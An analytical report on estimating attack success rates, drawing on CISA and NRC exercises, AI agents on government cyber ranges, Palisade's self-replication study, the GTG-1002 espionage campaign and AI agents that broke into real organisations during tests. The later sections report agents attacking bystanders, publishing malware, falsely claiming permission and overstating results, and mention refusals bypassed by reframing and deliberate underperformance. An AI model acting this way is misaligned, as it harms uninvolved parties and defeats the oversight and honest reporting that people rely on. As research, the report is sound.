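The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends teams to attack the networks of consenting organisations. Its alerts report 112 of these assessments for fiscal year 2021 (CISA, 2022), 121 for 2022 (CISA, 2023) and 143 for 2023 (CISA, 2024). CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) gives a success rate for each attack technique across 145 assessments, two more than the alert for that year reports.

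Each attempt here is a whole assessment, so these rates are per target. A single click on one of 500 deceptive emails counts as a success for the technique. CISA also highlights the most successful techniques at each stage of an attack, so an attacker who picked a technique at random would succeed less often. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the most successful techniques in 2022 were common methods such as phishing.

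Success rates for single techniques aren't enough to calculate the rate for a stage of an attack. Suppose that three ways into a network work in 40%, 30% and 30% of assessments. Testers could get into as few as 40% of the organisations, if all three work against the same poorly defended ones, or into all of them, if each works against different ones. Stage rates are also a poor guide to the rate for a complete attack. The sample attack in CISA's analysis for 2021 has 11 successive steps. If each step worked 90% of the time once the previous one had succeeded, the whole attack would work only 31% of the time.

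In nuclear security exercises, each attempt counted is a complete attack. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) visit each American nuclear power plant every three years and stage mock assaults on it, normally two per visit. The attackers try to reach and simulate destroying everything in a "target set", the smallest group of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. They use electronic equipment instead of live weapons.

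The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises in 2025, at power plants and one fuel facility. Guards defended the site effectively in 30 and failed in two. In the remaining exercise, they saved the target set as a whole but lost part of it. The attackers therefore succeeded in 6% of the exercises, or about once for every 15 failures. Counting partial destruction as success would raise the rate to 9%.

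Two defeats in one year may be partly bad luck for the guards. The NRC recorded eight defeats between 2018 and 2025, never more than two a year. If inspectors ran between 30 and 36 exercises each year, the defeat rate over the whole period was about 3%.

Some features of the exercises help the attackers. The inspectors spend a week on site studying the defences before designing the assault, and the rules allow one plant worker to help the intruders, according to *Nuclear inSecurity*, a blog post from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group. Other features help the guards. The operator knows when the exercise will take place and has two weeks to object to any part of the scenario that it considers unrealistic, according to the NRC's description of the programme. The nuclear industry's trade body manages one of the two teams of mock attackers, and two plant owners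 manage the other, though NRC inspectors and military advisers oversee both. The attackers have only the numbers, weapons and tactics that the NRC requires plants to withstand, so the 6% does not show how often a stronger force would succeed.

Failure rates can differ greatly between kinds of test. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* notes that nuclear plant guards failed in one of 23 NRC exercises in 2014, while airport screeners reportedly failed 95% of tests with mock explosives or banned weapons. An attacker at a nuclear plant has to get past barriers, alarms and armed guards, rather than the single checkpoint that an airport tester faces.

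The nuclear figures may soon become harder to compare over time. After 2028 the NRC plans to observe one exercise that the plant operator runs, instead of running its own.

### AI agents on simulated company networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests AI agents on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks built for attack. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack in Anterola and colleagues' table, on a network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI lets it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

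AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of its ten runs. There were no defenders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs. That version also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems that no model had solved before, in three of ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs, one more than in the table by Anterola and colleagues.

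AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers followed many recommended security practices and did not deliberately add a way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI switched off the models' built-in safeguards against hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

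GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out therefore seems fair, though counting it as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 100% to 92%.

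Some of the conditions made the task easier than AISI had intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position, and that AISI had to turn off some of Windows' protections. The computers ran automatic security software, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. The network was small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old systems that build up in a real company. The lack of users and old systems could have made it harder to attack, since careless users and forgotten machines often give intruders a way in.

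The success rate depends heavily on the target. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, an older range, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a hardened network. A forecaster who had only the results from the older range would have badly overestimated the model's chances against Zero Energy.

### Professionals and AI agents on a live network

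*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested people and AI agents on a large university's computer science network, which has about 8,000 machines, instead of a simulation. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses, with a student's level of access and up to ten hours of active work. They gave the same task to six existing AI agents and to two versions of ARTEMIS, their own system, in which one AI model directs several others. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but scored only the first ten.

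All ten professionals found at least one critical weakness that gave them control of a system or an administrator's powers. If each person's effort counts as one attempt, their success rate was 100%. The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall on a score that combined the difficulty and severity of each finding. Both versions reported 11 weaknesses, of which nine were real for the better version and six for the other. Three of the existing agents found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

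The 82% and 55% figures are the shares of reports that turned out to be correct, not the success rates of attacks. The people's share was 97%. Nobody counted the many probes that led to no report. False reports still matter for a forecast, because an agent that mistakes a failed break-in for a successful one may stop trying. ARTEMIS once treated being sent back to the login screen as proof that a password had worked.

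The university's IT department knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that it would normally have blocked, while a researcher watched the AI agents throughout. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, and the better one cost $59 an hour, about what a professional charges.

### AI agents that copy themselves

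The largest number of runs comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. The researchers asked models to break into a server and install a working copy of an AI model there. Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models had no access to their own files, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

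The targets were easy, with one simple flaw each and no defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find them. Some models often refused the task, so the result depends on whether a refusal counts as an attempt:

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
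| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |

The success rate per attempt leaves out refusals, because a model that refuses hasn't attempted anything. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B had the same success rate per attempt. Estimating how many of the next 100 runs will end in a working copy requires the last column, which includes refusals. There, GPT-5.4's rate is about half of Qwen3.6-27B's because GPT-5.4 refused more often.

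Breaking into the server was much easier than making a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 64% of the runs that it didn't refuse and made a working copy in 30% of those, which gives its success rate of 19%. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control in all 36 of its runs but made a working copy in only two (6%). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a success rate of 81%.

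Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could attack the next server. They started each later test from a successful copy, so a forecaster can multiply the success rates. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time against its first server, 9% against the next and 6% against the one after that. With one try at each server, all three attacks would succeed about one time in 1,000.

Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three break-ins, on machines in different countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. One success shows that such a chain is possible but little about how often it would work. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single specialised processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and each copy took between 30 and 60 minutes.

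### What ten tries can establish

Three successes in ten runs look like a success rate of 30%, but the true rate could be far from that. The exact 95% interval contains every rate that would not make the result very surprising. At its lower end, the chance of three or more successes in ten is only 2.5%. At its upper end, the chance of three or fewer is 2.5%:

P(3 or more successes in 10) = 0.025 when p ≈ 0.067

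P(3 or fewer successes in 10) = 0.025 when p ≈ 0.652

The interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%. At 7% the agent would fail 14 times for each success, and at 65% about once for every two successes. A forecaster who expects failures to give people warning would draw opposite conclusions from the two ends.

| Test | Successes | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, 2025: mock attackers defeat the guards | 2 of 33 | 6% | 0.7% to 20% |
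| AISI, The Last Ones: Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| AISI, The Last Ones: newer version of the same model | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| Air and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.6, without refusals | 29 of 36 | 81% | 64% to 92% |
| Lin and colleagues: professionals gain critical access | 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| AISI, Zero Energy: GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

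Claude Mythos Preview's rise from three successes in ten runs to six could be mostly chance. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by at least three successes about 26% of the time. Larger differences are less likely to be chance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on a range where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and luck could not plausibly explain that difference as long as AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than two or three runs.

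More runs would narrow the interval, and they aren't very expensive. Around 81 runs would bring it to about ten percentage points either side of 30%. At $85 each, the price of a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6, they would cost about $6,900.

But even 1,000 runs on one range would not show how the agent would do elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs all took place on the same network, with the same mistake in its set-up, so their results are correlated. The interval of 74% to 100% applies to further runs on Zero Energy. Zero Energy is only one hardened network, and one success in one try gives an interval of 2.5% to 100%. A forecaster with money for 100 more runs should therefore prefer ten runs on each of ten different networks.

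### How a real attack would differ

The lack of defenders probably inflates the AI results the most, but the size of the effect depends on how alert real defenders are. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an intruder in each hour. An attack that lasts 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would then succeed 45% of the time. One that lasts 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would succeed only 11% of the time, even though both models scored 100%.

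Many organisations take much longer than that to detect intruders. If the median dwell time were 14 days, as in Mandiant's data, and the chance of discovery were the same in every hour, the 15.4-hour attack would go unnoticed 97% of the time and the 42.6-hour attack 92% of the time. Real defenders would probably notice the agents in AISI's tests sooner than these figures suggest, because the agents had little reason to stay hidden, while the human intruders in Mandiant's cases were usually trying to.

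An agent on The Last Ones starts with access to the network, as an insider would, which also raises the measured success rate. If outsiders got that far in one attempt out of ten, a 60% success rate from there would become 6% for the complete attack. This correction doesn't apply to an AI agent that a company has already connected to its network.

Testers have permission to attack, so they can take risks that a criminal would avoid for fear of arrest, which raises their success rate. But they have to attack whichever organisation has signed up, while a criminal can look for a weak one, and they have to follow rules, both of which lower it. Lin and colleagues, for example, banned their participants from tricking the university's staff and allowed ten hours for work that usually takes one to two weeks. An AI agent that doesn't fear punishment would also take risks that a criminal would avoid,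 so tests may need less correction for deterrence when used to predict what AI agents would do.

Limits on computing power and human help make the AI figures too low for a well-funded attacker. Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached its limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have improved with more. Human guidance could also help. After ARTEMIS missed four weaknesses that people found, Lin and colleagues gave it hints of varying detail, and it found each of the four at least once. The Zero Energy results, however, are too high for an ordinary OpenAI customer because the safeguards were switched off. They are more relevant to an attacker who can get round the safeguards.

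A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test, and this could push the rate either way. Qwen models often refused to break into a server because they had no authorisation, but Air and colleagues could get round the refusals by calling the task a hacking contest or a safety evaluation. A model that believes nobody will get hurt may therefore attack more readily than it would in real life, which mainly inflates the number of attempts, not the share that succeed. A model that wanted to appear harmless could fail on purpose, making the measured success rate too low. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal this if the model did it every time.

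Even a complete count covers only the attacks that the organisers planned. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network, and staff traced the activity to an agent under evaluation. When an agent acts against someone outside the test, who never gave permission, the test's success rate does not include that attempt.

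## Attacks that people ran with AI agents

Spies and criminals have used AI agents to attack organisations that had not agreed to a test and whose security staff could fight back. A person decided to attack in each case, so these cases help estimate how often an agent's attack succeeds, but not how often an agent would decide to attack. The best-documented campaign got into roughly 10% to 20% of its targets. Reported breaches then rose sharply in autumn 2026, but nobody has published a count of the attempts over the same period.

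### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

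A human operator started each attack by entering a target. The group's software split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators pretended to work for security firms that were testing defences. The agents mapped the target's network, found a weakness and wrote code to exploit it. They needed a person's approval to break in, to use stolen passwords on further systems, and to choose which data to take.

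Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In its example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. An operator who spends ten minutes on each four-hour break-in could in principle run 24 at once, so the AI mainly lets an operator make more attempts. The 80% to 90% figure does not measure how much the AI contributed to success, because a person who picks weak targets or rejects a bad plan may matter more than hours of automated scanning.

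The success rate per target depends on what "a handful" means:

| Confirmed intrusions | Success rate per target | 95% interval | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 10% | 2% to 27% | 9 |
| 4 of 30 | 13% | 4% to 31% | 6.5 |
| 5 of 30 | 17% | 6% to 35% | 5 |
| 6 of 30 | 20% | 8% to 39% | 4 |

Taken together, the intervals range from more than 40 failures per success to fewer than two. The true rate could also be higher than the table shows, because Anthropic counted only the intrusions it could confirm and spent ten days banning accounts, which may have cut off some attacks. If ten of the 30 attempts were unfinished, five successes among the other 20 would be a rate of 25%. A stricter definition of success, such as obtaining valuable secrets, would lower the rate. All 30 attempts also came from one team using one set of software, so the intervals are a weak basis for predicting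 the next campaign's success rate.

Among British businesses that noticed an attack in a year, 19% suffered a bad outcome, which falls within the range. This is weak support for using the human figure as a starting point, because most of those businesses faced crude mass attacks, while GTG-1002 chose its victims.

Claude also often overstated its findings to its operators. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries, so the group had to check everything. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The overstatement is also a reason to distrust any success rate taken from an attacking agent's own notes.

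Some outside specialists complained that they couldn't check the account. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that it made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Anthropic named no victims, gave no results for individual targets and released none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let other investigators recognise the campaign. Anthropic could also see only what the group did through Claude. It is therefore the only source for the link to the Chinese state, the number of intrusions and the AI's share of the work.

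### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each user's activity on Claude with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Verizon included 11 months of the results in its 2026 breach report.

The comparison produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics in the catalogue, from scouting a target to doing damage. Most users wanted help with preparation. Two thirds of all users (560) used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to spread from one machine to others inside a network (lateral movement).

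Those two figures describe how people used Claude, so they can't be treated as stages in the chain from attempt to success, and 6.5% is not the share of attackers who got far enough to spread. The 54 exclude anyone who spread through a network by hand or with another company's model, and some of the 54 may have failed. Guru and colleagues also gave every user a risk score from 0 to 100, but they warn that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The score adds up the user's threat, the model's contribution and the possible harm, whereas RAND's formula multiplies its terms, so a user with no known victim can still score highly.

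The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users could score higher without being more skilled. Technical sophistication correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, and the median user employed 16 techniques in both halves. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users employed as many, so a forecaster could not have picked out the group by counting techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to the software around the model, which let Claude carry out one stage after another with little human help.

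Accounts that one provider has banned are a biased sample of attackers. Anthropic has to notice a user before it can ban them, so careful attackers are missing. People who run a freely available model on their own computers are also missing, since no provider can ban them. Guru and colleagues kept only the banned accounts with enough detail to map, and one attacker may hold several accounts. The ban also interrupts the attack, so the sample can't show how the attack would have ended.

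Better detection could even explain the rise in risk. At the start, there were 0.50 medium-or-higher-risk users for every low-risk one, and by the second half there were 1.28. If the attackers themselves had not changed, Anthropic's chance of catching riskier users, relative to low-risk ones, must have grown about 2.5 times, which is a big improvement for six months. But Anthropic strengthened its detectors after the GTG-1002 campaign, partway through the study, and Guru and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the increase.

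Collections that draw on many sources don't depend on one provider, but they still lack failed attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks in which somebody used AI or credibly seems to have done so, including 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. The AI assisted a human in 197 of them and ran the attack on its own in only 25. *AI Hacking Incidents* warns that it counts what people noticed and wrote up. Without the failures, a success rate can't be calculated. For example, the hacker described in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) breached 14 companies, which would be a success rate of 70% if there were 20 attempts and 0.7% if there were 2,000.

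### The rise in autumn 2026

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued security fixes at record rates over the summer of 2026, but that there was no comparable rise in attacks by 22 September. Two months later, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

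The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that direct a language model through an attack. Developers originally built these programs for security testing. The NCSC called the attacks quick, persistent and cheap, but not novel. They exploited known weaknesses, and good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks.

Speed is the best-documented change. Johnson quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, who said an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina as a target and asked an AI agent for a way in. The agent found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes. Todd reports in *FBI ARTEX Alert* that the FBI has seen attackers using ARTEX, the most widespread of the frameworks, go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

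Japan's privacy regulator received 303 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). It received 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to the Nippon.com article *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily average rose fivefold, from about 10 to 52.

The share of breach reports involving more than 10 million people also rose, from 0.16% (2 of 1,264) in April to September to 0.48% (4 of 830) in October. But six cases are too few to show that breaches became more severe. If the share had stayed constant, there would still have been about a 17% chance of four or more of the six falling in October.

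Security firms elsewhere saw a smaller and less even rise. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 cyber response, technology and insurance firms. Most reported a dramatic increase in breaches in October, and many put it between 30% and 100%. Sophos and Huntress saw no change from the previous October. Rapid7 saw incidents rise by 41%, but the number of severe ones stayed level.

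Busy firms' caseloads are an imperfect measure, because the firms can count only the work they accept. The Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Some attackers were also overloaded. When one victim tried to pay a ransom, the gang said it was too busy and asked the company to wait.

### More attempts or a higher success rate

A count of breach reports is the product of four quantities:

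reports = attempts × success rate × victims per success × share of victims that report

Japan's fivefold rise could come from any of these factors. The number of victims per successful attack can rise suddenly when attackers hit a shared supplier. An attack on 13 November on KARTE, a service that the Japanese company Plaid runs for other businesses, affected about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, the regulator would receive more reports from that one attack than it received in total from April to mid-October.

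Suppose, though, that the last two quantities stayed the same. The first two then have very different implications for how much warning people get. In this made-up example, successes rise from 10 to 50 a day, about as much as Japan's reports did:

| Cause of the rise | Attempts per day | Success rate | Successes per day | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 99 |
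| More attempts only | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 99 |
| Higher success rate only | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 19 |
| Both | 2,500 | 2% | 50 | 49 |

Most of the autumn evidence points to more attempts. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) describes a count of consoles, the web pages from which people control ARTEX. Fewer than 10 new consoles appeared each week in August, but between 900 and 1,300 a week appeared after the developer withdrew the code in October. This increase was at least ninetyfold, far more than the rise in breaches anywhere. However, a console that moves to another server is counted twice, and many consoles belong to researchers and legitimate testers. The number of attempts per console also varies. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a campaign in which one operator used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries.

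Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed level, which also fits many low-effort attempts by people who rarely get far. The NCSC's view that the frameworks' tools give attackers nothing they could not already get fits this too. If many of the new attackers are beginners, the average success rate could even fall while each of them does better than they would have without AI.

But whether agents raise the success rate or only the number of attempts depends on what counts as one attempt. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC says the frameworks search exhaustively and learn instantly from failure. Suppose that each possible weakness has a 1% chance of letting an attacker in, independently of the others. A person who checks 20 of them gets in 18% of the time, while an agent that checks 200 gets in 87% of the time. The success rate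 per target rises almost fivefold even though the rate per action stays the same, so for the company under attack, more attempts amount to a higher success rate. The effect is much weaker at a well-run company with no weaknesses to find.

The success rate per action may also rise once attackers get better models. After OpenAI's newest models took over the Zero Energy test network, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The attackers it had described a week earlier were mostly using cheap open models or illegally resold access.

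To separate the two effects, researchers need a count of attempts that does not depend on whether they succeed. Security companies could get one from decoy computers, which exist only to attract and record attacks, provided they keep the same decoys in place throughout. If attacks on the decoys rose fourfold while breaches rose fivefold, the success rate per attempt would have risen by a quarter. Regulators would also have to record when each breach began and which reports stem from the same attack, so that 2,200 reports about one supplier count as one success. Decoys would still miss an attacker who had already chosen a victim, and because agents are now noisier than earlier human attackers, their failures could be overcounted by comparison.

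The attackers' own records would be a better source, and some are already exposed. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre (2026) found more than 20 unprotected control panels for another framework, Cairn, that criminals or spies were probably using. The panels show how operators choose targets and direct their agents. A tally of every target and its outcome would give a success rate that includes failures, but only for attackers careless enough to leave their panels open. Researchers would also have to confirm each break-in with the victim, since an agent may record a success that never happened.

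## AI agents that acted without authorisation

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. The best-documented cases began as tests of hacking skill, in which a developer or government institute gave the agent a different target. Testers record what agents do, so investigators could search the transcripts. The share of runs in which an agent is known to have attacked an outsider varies from about one in 24,000 to one in 12, mainly because some tests gave agents far more opportunity than others. Most counts leave out failed attacks, so they don't give a success rate.

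### Four break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. By the next day they had found three incidents across six runs.

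In each test, the agent had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

In August, while gathering records for an outside inquiry, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the July search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and tests unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

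| Model | Runs | What the agent did | Time before Anthropic noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | gained administrator access to an outsider's system and read one person's details | six to eight months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | took passwords and customer data from a company with almost the same name as the fictional target | at most 16 weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | at most 16 weeks |
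| Internal research model | 1 | broke into one company's systems | about three to eight weeks |

The times are estimates. Anthropic dates the earliest of the three July findings to April, and the internal model's reasoning mentions June 2026 as the current date.

The incidents went unnoticed for so long because there was very little monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations it knew of at the time, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Two cases are too few to estimate how likely victims are to detect an attack. Even if each had a 78% chance of noticing, both would miss it 5% of the time.

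Claude Mythos 5 published its software on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs are installed. PyPI's security systems removed the software within an hour. Automated defences can therefore stop part of an attack long before anyone learns that an AI agent was responsible.

In the same run, the agent settled on its plan after about 70 actions but did not publish the software until about action 1,400. In between, it tried and failed to register with many email providers, get a phone number and find money to pay for one. These failures could have served as warnings, and anyone watching would have had hours to intervene.

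### Accident or attempt?

Anthropic's explanation changed within six weeks. In July it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" and blamed the open connection and the false instructions more than the models. On 31 August it described a security failure combined with two alignment problems, meaning faults in how the models tended to behave. In September it called the behaviour misaligned, saying the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

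The reason an agent acted without authorisation affects the count of hostile attempts, because accidents don't belong in it. An agent that sincerely believes a real company is a simulation is like an employee who deletes a live database thinking it is a test copy.

An agent that carries on whether or not its target is real has made an attempt, and the evidence of this is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly said that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly recognised such evidence at only 1% of its actions. Researchers then replayed the run from just before the agent committed to its plan. Adding stronger signs of a real network raised the share of replays in which the agent said the target might be real from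 about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. It abandoned its route only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet.

When questioned during replays, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission. When researchers asked who had given it permission, it always admitted that it had none. Its attacks also count as attempts because they were deliberate and unauthorised, even if the model mistakenly believed it had permission.

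The January incident is closer to an accident. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times. For nearly the whole incident, it treated the outside machines as part of the exercise.

Anthropic found it encouraging in July that the internal research model stopped once it recognised a real company, but in replays from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further block of ten actions, it would still be attacking after 100 actions 57% of the time (0.945^10). The model may have stopped by luck, so this is weak evidence that newer models reliably stop themselves.

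Anthropic carried out this analysis on its own models and relied heavily on AI graders to classify the results. It has signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation.

### What to divide by

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,002, and six runs is one in 23,501. Neither is a success rate, because most of the runs never tried to reach a real system. Those runs are neither successes nor failures. The number of runs with a break-in is the product of four terms:

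runs with a break-in = all runs × P(opening) × P(attempt | opening) × P(success | attempt)

A run had an opening if the agent could reach an outsider and had some reason to, such as a task it couldn't finish. Suppose that 100 of the 141,006 runs had an opening. If agents attacked outsiders in 30 of those runs and broke in six times, the success rate was 20%. If they attacked in only six and broke in every time, it was 100%. The published totals are consistent with both rates.

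Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million. Adding another billion transcripts of Claude doing routine tasks, such as correcting spelling, would let Anthropic report a lower rate without making the agents any safer.

The seven runs alone give a success rate of 100%, because Anthropic was looking for runs in which an agent got in. Anthropic's review of its recent internal tests found near misses, in which models used various faults in the test set-up without compromising any outside system. It did not publish a count of these cases.

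The success rate within a single run also depends on the choice of denominator. Anthropic's internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and breached one, a rate of 0.011% per target scanned. But a scan may only check whether a machine responds. Anthropic later clarified that the model had tried to access several neighbouring systems and got into one. If "several" means five, the success rate per target attacked was 20%. The rate per run was 100%, because the one run included a breach.

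Claude Mythos 5 obtained usable passwords from one of the 15 systems that installed its software (7%). Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that deliberately install new software to check it. The agent's intended victim was a fictional company, so its one success was against a bystander it hadn't known existed.

The agents gained unauthorised access in all seven runs, but none appears to have found its flag, so the success rate depends on whether it counts access or goals reached. Records of human crime rarely show such a wide gap between the two, because a thief who gets into a bank usually wants the money there. A reckless agent can do damage while pursuing a goal it never reaches, so forecasters who care about harm should count unauthorised access as a success.

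### How often other models do the same

Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking test to estimate how often an agent would attack when it had the chance. The simulation's only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Across 150 runs, researchers counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system, planting malicious software or deceiving a person.

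| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Claude Mythos 5 is the outlier. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did much better than it but no better than the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the table doesn't show steady progress across generations.

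These percentages are closest to P(attempt | opening). They say nothing about how often an attack on a defended system would work.

The rates in ordinary use are probably lower, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often such impossible tasks arise in practice. In every harmful run, the model had also said, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. That is only partly reassuring, because Claude Mythos 5 said the same thing while attacking real systems.

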